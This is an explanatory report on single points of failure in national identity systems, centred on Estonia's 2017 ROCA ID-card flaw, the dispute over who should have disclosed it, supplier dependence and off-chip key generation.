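# Single points of failure in national identity systems and AI-driven impersonation

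## How a national identity system works and where it can fail all at once

A national identity system is the set of registers, credentials and procedures through which a state establishes who its residents are and lets them prove it to others. Many such systems now work online, so people can use one identity to access their tax accounts, medical records and bank accounts, and sometimes to vote. Estonia requires citizens living there to hold an identity card from the age of 15, and its chip lets them sign contracts, declare taxes and vote. *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem*, a 2025 overview from Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet, the state's information system authority, describes the whole system. India's Aadhaar enrolled more than 1.1 billion people in under seven years, according to the Center for Global Development's *Identification Revolution*.

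A national identity system is convenient because hospitals, banks and tax offices can all rely on the same check instead of each working out who a person is. A fault in that check can therefore affect all of them on the same day. So can a method of deceiving it, which is why AI-generated faces, voices and documents matter to a subject that otherwise belongs to cryptography and reliability engineering.

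### One identity, from enrolment to replacement

Leena, an invented person, has just moved to an invented country whose identity system works much like Estonia's. She first goes to a police office, where an official examines her passport, takes her photograph and fingerprints, and enters her in the population register. This first check and recording is called enrolment. Estonia separates it from the later check made before each new card or app is issued. A mistake in a later check gives one card to the wrong person, but a mistake at enrolment creates a record for someone who doesn't exist or ties a real name to the wrong face, and every credential issued afterwards repeats the error.

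The register gives Leena a number. In Estonia the number is public by design, and a former senior official has called it a person's "digital name". Knowing it does not let anyone obtain more information about her. Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet contrasts this with the US Social Security number, which works more like a password, since someone who can recite another person's number may gain access to that person's records. A leaked list of numbers is therefore much more serious under the American design than under the Estonian one.

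Next she needs a credential, which she will use to prove she is the person in the register. Hers is a card with a chip that holds key pairs. A key pair is two very long numbers that a device generates together. The private key stays in the chip, and the public key can be given to anyone. The chip applies the private key to a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching private key and that the message hasn't changed since, but they can't use the public key to make a signature. Leena can therefore prove that she holds the private key without revealing it, whereas she would have to hand over a password before anyone could check it. This assumes that nobody can work out a private key from its public key, which proved false for many Estonian cards in 2017.

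A public key does not show who owns it, so Leena also needs a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to her. Trust service providers issue and manage these certificates. For many years, the provider for Estonia's cards was the company now called SK ID Solutions, which banks and telecoms firms founded in 2001. An Estonian card carries one key pair and certificate for logging in and another for legally binding signatures. Each has its own PIN, so someone who tricks Leena into revealing her login PIN still cannot sign a loan agreement in her name.

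Besides the ID card, Estonians can use Mobile-ID, which keeps the private keys on a phone's SIM card, or Smart-ID, an app that splits the keys between the phone and a central server and never joins the parts.

Now Leena wants to see her tax return. The tax office is a relying service: it accepts the identity system's word about who she is. Its server sends a fresh random value to her card. She types her PIN, the chip signs the value, and the signature goes back with her certificate. The server then runs three checks:

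- that a recognised provider issued the certificate;
- that the certificate is still valid, which usually means querying the provider's status service;
- that the public key in the certificate fits the signature.

The random value is new each time, so an attacker cannot reuse a recording of an earlier login. The tax office knows only that the person logging in has Leena's card and PIN, but it treats that person as Leena.

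Some countries identify people by their bodies instead of a card. In India, a resident gives an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint or iris scan, and software compares the scan with the one taken at enrolment. This biometric match is a matter of degree, whereas a signature is either valid or not, so someone has to set a threshold for how close the scans must be. A strict threshold raises the false rejection rate, which *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Electronic Identity Management Systems* (Bottarelli, Epiphaniou and colleagues, 2025) defines as the percentage of valid inputs that a system wrongly rejects. A lax threshold lets in more strangers. Face checks over the internet also need a liveness check, which tests that a real person, not a picture or recording, is in front of the camera. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, added controls against injected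 images and deepfakes.

When Leena loses her card, she phones a helpline, and the provider either suspends both certificates, which is reversible, or revokes them permanently. The system has no record of the loss until she phones. Page, Mitwicki and Pietrus (2026), in *From Newtonian to Relativistic IAM*, treat this gap as a structural limit of any scheme in which one authority holds the definitive record of a person, because some events happen offline and there is no channel for reporting them to the record-keeper. Even after she phones, there can be a delay. Kamenik, Laud and colleagues (2022), in *SPOF2.3*, a study for the Estonian authority, note that EU law gives providers of qualified certificates, the kind behind legally binding signatures, up to 24 hours to publish a revocation after it is requested.

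To get a new card, she returns to the office, where an official compares her with her register entry. She leaves with new keys and certificates but the same number. She can no longer open files that were encrypted to the old card, because only the old private key could decrypt them.

Losing the card would have caused her less trouble if she had also had the app, which is why Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet advises residents to keep several types of credential. Residents can use their ID card to open a Smart-ID account online without visiting an office. A thief with a working card and its PINs might do the same, so the backup is only as secure as the card used to open it.

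### Where the checking stops

Each check in Leena's login depends on another. The tax office accepts the signature because it fits the public key, accepts the public key because of the certificate, and accepts the certificate because it recognises the provider. It recognises the provider because the state has put the company on an official list of trusted providers. The checks end with that list. A root of trust is the register, key or authority that every other check in an identity system finally relies on. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines it as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." NIST's *trust anchor* entry describes a key that users trust because it came built into their hardware or software, or reached them by some other secure route, and not because a higher authority vouches for it.

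Leena's country has two roots of trust, the provider and the register, because the provider can only certify the name that the register supplies. The register establishes who Leena is, and the provider uses its signing key to certify which key is hers. People who rely on these roots cannot fully check either one. Kamenik and colleagues write that outsiders cannot fully verify that the provider's certificates match reality and have to trust them based on its reputation.

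A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops or corrupts the whole system because nothing independent can stand in for it. Open Risk Manual's *Single Point of Failure* also stresses that there is typically no alternative. A root of trust is nearly always a single point of failure, because nothing above it can contradict a false entry. But not every single point of failure is a root of trust. For example, an outage of the status service can block every login in the country, even though no chain of trust ends there.

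A bottleneck limits how fast a system can work, and people often mistake it for a single point of failure. If the only card-printing plant makes 3,000 cards a day and 10,000 people apply, some applicants wait a few days, but existing cards keep working. Adding printers solves this problem. Adding servers does not reliably remove a single point of failure, because ten servers running the same faulty software will fail together.

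Engineers call that last event a common-cause failure: one fault disables several parts that people thought were independent. The idea comes largely from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) sets four criteria. Two or more components must fail or be in a state that would make them fail. They must do so close enough in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt. The failures must come from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism, and they must lie within the defined boundary of the component. The coupling mechanism is whatever the parts have in common, and the report sorts these mechanisms by quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. Identity systems have had failures involving at least two of these categories, since the Estonian cards of 2017 shared a design and the South Korean government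 systems knocked out by a data centre fire in 2025 shared a building.

The terms "single point of failure" and "common-cause failure" overlap in practice. *Common cause failures*, a University of Idaho textbook chapter, describes a common-cause failure as "creating a single point of failure". It helps to use "single point of failure" for the shared part, such as a chip design or a building, that exists before anything goes wrong, and "common-cause failure" for the event in which that part fails.

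### An impostor gets in, everyone is locked out, or data gets out

A national identity system can fail by accepting an impostor, locking out the people it serves, or leaking personal data. These failures call for different and sometimes opposite remedies. Bottarelli and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the Alan Turing Institute, score security, privacy, resilience and reliability separately, and criticise existing standards for mostly covering only security and privacy. A system that scores well on one of the four may still score poorly on the others.

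Backup providers can protect people from being locked out without stopping impostors. Kamenik and colleagues compared several ways of organising Estonia's certificates and examined what an attacker could do after taking over one provider.

| Arrangement | Can the attacker stop logins? | Can the attacker forge certificates? | Must relying services change their software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | Yes | Yes | No |
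| Two providers, and a certificate from either is enough | No | Yes | No |
| Three providers, and two must agree | No | No | Yes |

The middle row prevents lockout but not forgery, because relying services will accept whichever provider the attacker controls. The bottom row prevents both, but it requires three active providers, two valid certificates for every user and new software at every relying service. Kamenik and colleagues recommended something close to the middle row, with one active provider and a passive one that keeps an up-to-date copy of every certificate's status and takes over in an emergency. They acknowledged that the country would have to trust both companies. They also considered dividing users into groups that each depend on particular providers, which confines a forger to one group but makes lockout more likely.

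A strict validity check has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If the tax office refuses every login unless the provider confirms at that moment that the certificate is still good, Leena's stolen card stops working soon after her phone call. But when the status service is down, nobody can file a return. If the office instead accepts logins whenever it gets no answer, people can still file during an outage, but the stolen card also works again.

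Yes/no authentication, which World Bank slides from 2026 list among the safeguards for national systems, reduces the risk of data escape. A bank sends Leena's number and fingerprint scan, and the central system returns only "yes" or "no", so a thief who breaks into the bank finds no copy of her register entry from that exchange. But the bank still can't open an account while the central system is down, and the system also returns "yes" for a good enough copy of her fingerprint. The same slides recommend data centres in several regions, which guards against lockout but gives the state more copies to protect from theft.

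### What a backup is worth

Suppose Leena now has a card and a phone app, and each is unusable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are unusable at once 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time. That is 0.01%, or about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that both need an answer from one register, and the register is down 0.5% of the time, about 44 hours a year. Leena is stuck whenever the register is down, and also whenever the register is up but both of her credentials are not:

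0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

She cannot log in about 0.51% of the time, or roughly 45 hours a year. Nearly all of that is register downtime, so a third independent credential would save her about 52 minutes a year, while halving the register's downtime would save about 22 hours. In a card-based system like Estonia's, logging in more often depends in real time on the provider's status service than on the population register, but the same arithmetic applies.

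Even with the register left out, the assumption that the two credentials fail independently is fragile. Suppose a tenth of each credential's downtime comes from a cause that hits both at once, such as a failure at a supplier they share. Both are then down together about 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011 of the time. That is more than nine hours a year, about eleven times the original 53 minutes, although each credential is as reliable as before. The nuclear regulator's database exists to estimate the share of failures that have a common cause. Buying two different products doesn't guarantee independence either. NASA guidance for spacecraft prefers dissimilar backups to identical ones, but warns that they give no protection if the power for all of them runs through one conduit.

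Estonia's ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID look and work differently, but in 2025 all three used certificates from one company, SK ID Solutions. Kamenik and colleagues had already warned that a problem at this provider could disrupt nearly every other online service. An earlier study had rated attackers' ability to exploit the weakness as very low, but the authority still commissioned a redesign, which seems right given how much one failure could disrupt. Another company, Zetes, was due to start certifying new ID cards at the end of 2025. A resident with a new card and a Smart-ID account would then have certificates from two providers, but both would still depend on the same register entry.

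### What a state gets in return

A single register still has advantages. Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet points out that public bodies and many companies can skip identifying people, registering them and issuing credentials, because the state has already done it. In India, an Aadhaar number and a scan can satisfy the identity checks for opening a bank account, with no documents to collect and copy. A single register is also simpler to defend. Biometric Update's *centralized identity systems vs decentralized identity systems* (2024) notes that administrators can handle a breach, or change someone's access, from one place. If each person has exactly one identity, people cannot easily claim the same benefit twice under two names, and a single revocation takes effect at every service that relies on the system.

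Suppose instead that twenty services each ran their own enrolment. An impostor would look for the most careless desk and gain access to one service. A single shared desk can afford better staff and equipment, but anyone who gets past it gains access to all twenty. Outages also become more serious when services share a system. If twenty separate logins are each down for one day a year, on different days, Leena loses twenty service-days. If one shared login is down for a day, she loses the same twenty all at once. During a separate outage she can phone the hospital and reach someone with time to help, but during the shared one the whole country is phoning. Tariq Malik, a World Bank adviser, made the same point at a 2026 conference, saying that centralising concentrates risk until one failure can hurt millions of people at once, as reported in Biometric Update's *Governance can keep DPI working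 for people*.

Some critics doubt the benefits of centralisation. Safari Books Online's *The Mirage of Centralized Efficiency*, a chapter from an older book, argues that centralised identity doesn't scale because a directory is a hierarchy, while relationships between people and organisations form a web. Aadhaar's billion enrolments cast doubt on that claim, at least for the narrow job of verifying that people are who they say they are. Page and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. They accept that centrally held records run today's banks, hospitals and states, but see problems at the boundaries between systems, for instance where two countries hold conflicting records of the same person.

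A single identity also doesn't require a single database. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* describes how Estonia spreads its government data across separate systems and keeps duplicates in "data embassies", centres abroad that stay under Estonian control. Someone who breaks into one system therefore doesn't automatically gain access to the others. However, the shared number makes records easy to join, and Hungary's Constitutional Court ruled a universal personal number unconstitutional in 1991 for that reason. Estonia's Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet replies that the technology to monitor and prevent such joining did not exist then, and that the country's tracker for official data queries now provides it. The tracker covers only queries that pass through the state's own exchange, so it can't monitor joining done with copies of the data held elsewhere.

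## The 2017 flaw in Estonia's ID cards

On 30 August 2017 Estonian officials learned that some 800,000 of the country's ID cards had the same fault. More than half of Estonia's 1.3 million people held one of these cards, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) by Riigi Infosüsteemi Amet (RIA). The chips had all generated their keys with the same software, and the keys were so weak that a stranger could work out the private key from the public one. The researchers who found the flaw called it ROCA, the Return of Coppersmith's Attack, because they had adapted an earlier technique by the cryptographer Coppersmith.

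### Keys from too small a family

The cards used RSA, a common way of making key pairs. The chip picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product as the main part of the public key. Anyone who could split the product into those primes could work out the private key. Cryptographers believe that ordinary computers can't do this in a useful time if the primes are long enough and the chip picks them at random.

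Picking primes at random is slow on a smartcard because most candidates turn out not to be prime. Infineon Technologies, the German company that made the chips, supplied card makers with a library of ready-made code that built its candidates to a fixed pattern. The resulting primes were the right length but came from a much smaller family than primes of that length normally do. Nemec, Sys and colleagues think Infineon most likely adopted the pattern to save time (*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, ACM CCS security conference, 2017).

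Traces of the pattern survive in the public key. An ordinary laptop can detect within microseconds whether a key came from this library, and someone who knows the pattern can then compute the primes at a cost that a determined attacker could afford. The attacker needs neither the card nor the PIN. CRoCS, a laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, stressed in its *Public disclosure* of 16 October 2017 that the chip's random number generator worked properly. The fault lay in what the library did with the random numbers, so every RSA key it generated had the pattern.

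The researchers found the flaw without seeing the code. For an earlier study, they had collected large numbers of keys generated by smartcards. The keys from Infineon's chips had unusual statistics, and at the end of January 2017 the researchers worked out why.

### One library in many kinds of document

Estonia was the only country where outsiders could measure how widespread the flaw was, because it ran a public directory of its citizens' keys. Nemec and colleagues sampled 130,152 citizens at random and found weak keys for 71,417 of them (54.87%). Most of the rest presumably held older cards, since those issued before 16 October 2014 had a different chip. All 4,414 keys they sampled from e-residents, foreigners to whom Estonia issues a digital identity, were weak. They found no weak keys among 30,471 Mobile-ID users.

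Four years earlier, researchers had broken some of Taiwan's citizen cards, recovering 265 private keys from a database of 3.2 million. A manufacturing defect had spoiled the random numbers on some of those cards. Estonia's cards, by contrast, had a common-cause failure, in which one design decision at a foreign company weakened hundreds of thousands of cards. The cards still worked normally for their owners, but they could no longer keep other people out.

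Mobile-ID did not have the flaw, so Estonia had a working backup. But by December 2017 it had only 160,000 users, 26,000 of whom had joined during the crisis, compared with 800,000 faulty cards.

The same library was also used far beyond Estonia. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) gives a total of at least a billion chips. It lists ten other places whose identity documents contained them: Slovakia, Austria, Poland, Bulgaria, Kosovo, Italy, Taiwan, Spain, Brazil and Malaysia. Computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu also contained them, as the security chips that protect start-up and disk encryption.

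The figure of a billion is uncertain. Nemec and colleagues estimated that "at least tens of millions" of devices were vulnerable, and the two figures may differ partly because they count different things. A card with an Infineon chip is at risk only if its maker also used Infineon's library to generate RSA keys, and many makers wrote their own code. Nemec and colleagues tested six payment cards with Infineon chips and found no weak keys. Gemalto, which made Estonia's cards, told a reporter for IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* that only one of its national identity customers used the Infineon library. A weak key also does little harm on a card that nobody uses online, but Estonians used theirs for close to 5,000 public and private services, and for most of these services a visit in person was no longer an acceptable alternative.

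### What the certifiers missed

The chips had passed the security tests that governments ask for. Nemec and colleagues found the library in devices approved under FIPS 140-2, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, and under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, at level 5 of 7 with additions. Infineon's defence makes the failure look worse, because the company told Reuters that its prime-generating method, Fast Prime, had official certification and that the certifiers had found no mathematical weakness in it (Busvine, 2017, *Infineon says has fixed encryption flaw found by researchers*).

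The evaluators may have missed the flaw partly because they had little to examine. According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, without the source, even for certification. But that can't fully explain the miss, because the researchers had even less and found the flaw from the keys alone. A statistical check on a large set of generated keys would have shown that something was wrong.

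Certification may have helped the fault spread. Nemec and colleagues note that developers had good reasons to choose the library, because it included protections against physical attacks on the chip that they would otherwise have had to build themselves. So the safest choice for each card maker was to use the same code as the others. Nemec and colleagues suggest having two or more independent implementations generate each key together, so that a mistake in one does not ruin the result. They acknowledge that this requires changes to protocols and interfaces, which makes it a poor fit for systems already in use.

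The crisis left Estonian officials sceptical of security certification. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a master's thesis based on interviews with 41 Estonian experts who had dealt with the crisis, quotes one who listed the laboratory, the German agency and the French agency that a product must satisfy and concluded that "actually there is nothing that protects us". This is too harsh as a general verdict, since nobody counts the flaws that certifiers catch. But certified Infineon chips had another flaw, EUCLEAK, which came to light after ROCA. An Austrian signature card lost its official status because of it in June 2025, according to WKO, Austria's economic chamber.

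### From the researchers' message to the suspension

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and agreed to keep it from the public for eight months. Microsoft, Google and several computer makers used the time to prepare updates, but Estonia did not know about the flaw.

Austria encountered the flaw first. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said that a card from the Austrian private sector contained the faulty chip, and that a notice about it went to the other EU member states. The thesis dates the notice to summer 2019, evidently a mistake for 2017. Experts in Estonia and many other countries read the notice, but it was so general that they did not realize it concerned them. In June, Infineon's representative in Estonia denied that the Austrian fault had anything to do with Estonian chips.

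Late in the evening of 30 August, the researchers' own message arrived in the general mailbox of CERT-EE, the part of RIA that handles security incidents. A few hundred Estonian IT specialists spent a week responding to it, according to Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones*. The newspaper also reported that most of the affected chips were in Estonian cards, which was badly wrong and suggests how little anyone in the country yet knew about the scale of the problem.

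The government went public on 5 September. In RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), the authority's director, Taimar Peterkop, called the risk theoretical and announced that the authority had restricted access to the directory of public keys. This was sensible, since an attacker has to start from a public key and the researchers had collected hundreds of thousands of them from the directory. But the restriction couldn't undo earlier copying or hide the keys that Estonians share whenever they log in, because the card sends a certificate containing its public key each time.

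Switching the cards off at once would have kept impostors out, but it would also have locked out legitimate users. Valtna-Dvořák lists the health system, the tax board, the government's document exchange and financial transactions among the services it would have disrupted. On 5 September the authority judged the risk "not enough to cancel the cards", according to the timeline in *Estonian eID article* (2017) by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups that was critical of how Estonia handled the affair.

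Local elections were six weeks away, and about 35% of Estonian voters used their digital identity to vote online. Some politicians wanted to postpone the elections. Officials replied that the computing costs made large-scale fraud inconceivable, and the elections went ahead on 15 October with online voting. The security expert Bruce Schneier had no technical details, but he had guessed from the start, in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (2017), that things were "worse than the politicians are saying".

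The day after the vote, the researchers published their summary and a public tool for recognising weak keys, but they withheld the method for breaking the keys until a conference at the end of the month. The day the summary came out, an official of the Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards, said in RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017) that the findings gave no reason to suspend or revoke any certificates.

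On 2 November 2017, with the full paper on the flaw now public, the cabinet decided to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 ID cards. The Police and Border Guard Board did so at midnight on the night of 3 November. Prime minister Jüri Ratas said that the flaw's worldwide reach had drawn the attention of international cybercrime networks. The cards stayed valid as physical documents, and some 35,000 people who needed theirs for work, including doctors, could renew their certificates first. On 25 October the authorities had released software that moved the cards from RSA to another kind of key, so cardholders could restore their cards' digital functions, which would not have been possible in September.

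Waiting until the remedy was ready was defensible while the method was secret, but the reassurance of 16 October was weaker than it sounded. Using only that day's summary, Daniel J. Bernstein and Tanja Lange, cryptographers who had no part in the original work, built an attack 25 percent more efficient than the original. They announced it on 5 November, two days after the suspension. If they could do it in under three weeks, other capable people could have too.

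### The price of breaking one card

According to the summary of 16 October, computing the private half of a 2048-bit key, the kind on Estonian cards, would cost up to $40,000 in rented computing power, and half that on average. By 6 November, estimates were far lower. Goodin (2017), in *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed*, reported Bernstein and Lange's view that better-suited hardware might bring the average down to $2,000 in energy. Dan Cvrcek, whose company had helped with the original research, thought a cost below $1,000 was possible.

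Much of this drop reflects a switch from the price of renting computers to the price of electricity for someone who already owned them. The full paper by Nemec and colleagues gives both for the same attack: about $40,000 to rent in the worst case, and $944 in energy for an attacker who breaks enough keys for the equipment to pay for itself. The 25 percent gain was a real improvement in the method. More importantly, the rental price had never been the right one for a state or a large criminal group.

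How reassuring these sums are depends on what the attacker wants. Stealing 10,000 votes would have cost around $200 million at the October average and $20 million at Bernstein and Lange's lower figure, which is a lot to spend on control of some town councils. But Bernstein and Lange pointed out that compromising 10 percent of the cards used in a national vote might be enough to change the result. The cost of attacking a single person was low from the beginning, since an attacker might well pay $20,000 to sign contracts as a company's director or read a politician's medical file.

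### Who told Estonia, and when

Infineon had known about the flaw for 210 days when the researchers' message reached Estonia, which then had only two months before publication. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said certificate renewal started without proper testing because of the rush. In November, a public dispute began over who should have given the warning.

Andreas Lehmann, who ran Gemalto's Estonian representative Trüb Baltic, wrote on LinkedIn that he had told the police board and RIA on 15 June that the chip's library could generate weak keys. He suggested that the authorities had kept quiet to avoid spoiling their summer holidays. Prime Minister Ratas replied that the state had received no such notice by that date, and that the contract required any such notice to be in writing and digitally signed. ERR News, the English service of Estonia's public broadcaster, reported both the post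 and the reply in *Ratas*.

RIA officials did not quite agree. Peterkop called Lehmann's story a lie and said that nothing had reached the authority "either verbally or in writing". But Margus Arm, who headed RIA's work on electronic identity, confirmed in ERR News' *RIA representative* that he had spoken to Lehmann by phone on 15 June. Arm said Lehmann told him only that there "may be a problem" and that the company would look into it. Arm said he asked again a week later and learned nothing new. Lehmann also attended a regular meeting at the police board on 15 June and, according to the board, did not mention the matter.

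Infineon said that it had informed its customers and that telling Estonia was Gemalto's responsibility, as ERR News' *Paper* reports. Gemalto did not clearly tell the newspaper Eesti Päevaleht when it had learned of the flaw. Gemalto later wrote to the police board that Lehmann's claim was not its public position, according to ERR News' *PPA still awaiting public apology from Gemalto*. In 2018 the board broke off settlement talks and announced a lawsuit over its costs. The board said it had disproved Gemalto's version with evidence, according to ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise*.

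Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president until 2016, criticized the companies most harshly. He told IT Pro that Infineon had known about the flaw since February and that neither it nor Gemalto had told Estonia. Global Voices quotes him as saying that Gemalto "informed commercial users but not the public sector (paying) clients". Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees offered two possible explanations. Either Gemalto saw Estonia as a small customer and did not understand how much depended on its cards, or the companies deliberately kept silent because a warning before the fix was ready would have raised the risk and hurt the chipmaker's reputation. The interviewees were on the Estonian side of the dispute, so their accounts cannot establish which explanation is correct.

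The Estonian account is better supported on the main point. The contract called for a signed document, nobody has made one public, and Gemalto disowned its own representative's claim. But the authorities bear some blame, because by the end of June they had received a call from their supplier about a possible problem and a notice from Austria about a faulty chip, and nobody connected the two.

The official channels were also badly suited to warning about a weakness that had not yet led to an incident, because EU rules on electronic identity only required states to report security incidents. When Estonia notified the other member states, officials were careful to call the problem a threat, partly because some feared that reporting an incident would force them to revoke the cards. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, praised the notice as detailed and technical, but Valtna-Dvořák reports that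 Spain, Slovakia and Poland, which all had the faulty chips, did not understand it properly.

### No known misuse

Nobody has reported anyone using the flaw to impersonate an Estonian. RIA had no reports of identity theft as of mid-October, Ratas knew of no cases at the time of the suspension, and Infineon knew of no successful attack anywhere. Valtna-Dvořák writes that not one card's encryption was broken, but nobody could know that.

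A forged login at the tax office would pass all three of the server's checks, because the certificate is genuine and the attacker has calculated the private key that matches it. The log would show an ordinary visit by the cardholder. She would still have her card, so she would have no reason to phone the helpline. She would find out only if she noticed something like missing money, a contract she never signed, or an unfamiliar entry on the state's tracker of data queries. An attacker who decrypted files copied earlier would have left no trace in any Estonian system, and suspending the certificates did nothing to protect those files.

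The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against mass fraud, since many of the thousands of victims would have noticed and the bill would have been enormous. It is much weaker evidence that nobody attacked a few well-chosen targets. The period in which an attack was possible was also longer than the 65 days between the message and the suspension. Estonia had been issuing the faulty cards since October 2014, and the researchers had needed only a large collection of keys to discover the pattern. Anyone else could have found it during those nearly three years, and the public key directory was open.

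## Dependence on a single supplier

Estonia had no contract with Infineon, the company whose code weakened its identity cards. It bought the cards from Gemalto, which used Infineon chips that came with the faulty library. People often call this kind of problem vendor lock-in, but the term covers three situations that need different remedies.

The most ordinary form of dependence is reliance, which means needing a supplier. Few countries make their own smartcard chips, so most have to buy them. A state can rely on one company for every card it issues and still replace that company at the next tender. Vendor lock-in in the strict sense begins when changing supplier would cost so much that the buyer cannot credibly threaten to do it. The supplier, knowing this, can charge more or take less care. Dependence can also come from a shared component, such as a chip or a piece of software, that many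 buyers have in common, often without knowing it. Changing supplier may not remove this dependence, because the next company may use the same component.

The ROCA vulnerability revealed that Estonia's ID cards shared a component. Estonia already had an alternative to its card maker, Gemalto. The Police and Border Guard Board had signed a contract with another company in April 2017, four months before researchers alerted Estonia to the flaw, according to ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender*. But the new cards were not due until the end of 2018, so during the crisis Estonia still depended on the cards it had already issued. Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair, estimated that replacing them would have taken at least a year, because new chips had to be certified and bought and the police offices had few staff.

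The chip market makes shared components likely. In The Parallax's *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card*, one of ROCA's discoverers put Infineon's share of the smartcard chip market at 20 to 30 percent. A government that chose its next card without asking who made the chip would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of getting Infineon again. Asking might not have told it much, because chip companies disclose even a device's technical specifications only under a non-disclosure agreement.

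### Estonia's card makers since 2001

Estonia has changed card maker three times, and on paper it looks like a buyer that can leave whenever it wants.

| Period | Card maker | How the company got the work | Certificates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2015 | Trüb | Made the first cards | SK ID Solutions |
| 2015 to end of 2018 | Gemalto | Bought Trüb | SK ID Solutions |
| End of 2018 to November 2025 | Oberthur, later Idemia | Won a tender | SK ID Solutions |
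| Since November 2025 | Thales | Won a tender | Zetes |

Estonia chose only two of these changes of supplier. Gemalto became its supplier by buying Trüb. The tender that followed shows how few companies compete for this work. According to The Baltic Course, a regional news site, the tender committee picked the French company Safran Morpho, but the 2017 contract went to another French company, Oberthur. The two merged that year to form Idemia.

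Gemalto challenged the award in court. On 28 December 2018, the Tallinn Administrative Court ruled that the contract was lawful, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Pohla & Hallmagi Successful for IDEMIA France in Dispute with Gemalto*. Gemalto's own contract ran out three days later.

In April 2019, Thales bought Gemalto and made it into its digital identity division. In spring 2024 the police board signed a contract with that division's Finnish company, Thales DIS Finland. Estonia had left Gemalto, sued it, and gone back to much the same business under another name. Thales may still have been the best bidder, but Estonia was choosing among a handful of companies that keep buying one another, so a different company name was weak evidence that the supplier had changed.

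A country also depends on its old suppliers after their contracts end, because people still use their cards. On 9 December 2026, more than 9,000 residents of Estonia and nearly 19,500 e-residents will lose the use of their digi-ID, a card that works only online. Tähismaa (2026), in *Politsei*, reported the police board's explanation that the EU had tightened its certification rules and the board's contract partner could not renew the certification of chips it had already supplied. The board did not name the partner, but the affected cards date from the years when Idemia made them. Officials found no security fault, and ordinary ID cards are unaffected. Residents cannot replace their digi-ID because Estonia stopped issuing them in May 2025. The police board recommends that they use the ID card, Smart-ID or Mobile-ID instead, and advises e-residents to start using Smart-ID or apply early for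 a new document.

Since Estonia changed contractors, Idemia no longer supplies new cards, and its successor knows that Estonia has replaced a supplier before. But Estonia's dependence on Idemia shrinks only as the company's cards expire, which takes up to five years, and its dependence on the small group of card makers does not shrink.

### Keys made outside the chip

Gemalto's cards had a second fault, unrelated to ROCA. The security of a smartcard depends on the chip generating its own private key and never releasing it. ERR News' *Rebuttal* reports that a representative publicly defending the Estonian card used this rule to reject a proposal that people generate their own keys, arguing that such keys would at some point have been in a computer whose security nobody could verify. It later turned out that the manufacturer had been putting many people's keys in such computers.

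In *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (USENIX Security, 2020), Arnis Parsovs of the University of Tartu used the public directory of certificates to show that several cardholders had the same key as someone else. Two chips that each pick large primes at random will practically never pick the same ones, so a machine outside the cards probably generated the key and wrote it to both. Cardholders who shared a key could impersonate each other, because each held the private key that matched the other's certificate. Parsovs also found certificates in which a manufacturing error had corrupted the public key. A corrupted number is no longer the product of two large primes and may be much easier to factor, and in one case this exposed the whole private key.

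The matching keys showed that the practice existed, but not how common it was. To measure that for the Estonian authorities, Cybernetica looked for the statistical traces that a key-generating program leaves in public keys, as the ROCA researchers had done. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that it found 74,581 cards whose keys came from outside the chip. The owners had all renewed their cards at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. Cards renewed from a home computer did not have the problem, according to *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, a notice on the state's identity website, ID.ee. By the time the authorities announced the fault in May 2018, only about 12,500 of the cards were still valid, and the police board cancelled their certificates from 1 June.

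Arne Ansper of Cybernetica guessed that the manufacturer generated keys outside the chip to save time. A chip may need minutes to generate a key, an outside machine is faster, and people were waiting at the desk.

This fault was less dangerous than ROCA in one respect, because a stranger could not calculate the private keys. Only someone with access to the machines, or to a copy of the keys, could misuse them, but that person would need neither the card nor the PIN. The authorities knew of no misuse, but Ansper doubted that even a thorough investigation could establish whether anyone had kept copies.

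The police board's own review found that the board had not known how the machines in its offices worked. Parsovs had told RIA of his suspicions in February 2017, but RIA did not take him at his word and asked Cybernetica to check only after it had dealt with ROCA. Parsovs pointed out in his doctoral thesis that security audits had missed the practice throughout the five years it went on, according to Harrik's article for the Estonian science portal Novaator. RIA's Margus Arm replied that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements and cannot detect faults in the requirements themselves. Audits do have that limit, but it does not explain this case, because the contract required the chip to generate the keys.

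The practice began in 2012, when Trüb still made the cards, and continued after Gemalto took over, with the machines working the same way under both companies.

### The claims against Gemalto

In late September 2018 the police board asked Harju County Court for a penalty of €152 million over the keys. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reported that Krista Aas, the board's deputy director, said Cybernetica's analysis showed that the breach required the contractor's "knowledge and deliberate action". The article gave the number of cards as more than 700,000, which seems to be a confusion with ROCA. Using the correct figure, the claim came to about €2,040 per card. The total was nearly four times the value of Oberthur's five-year contract, about €40 million.

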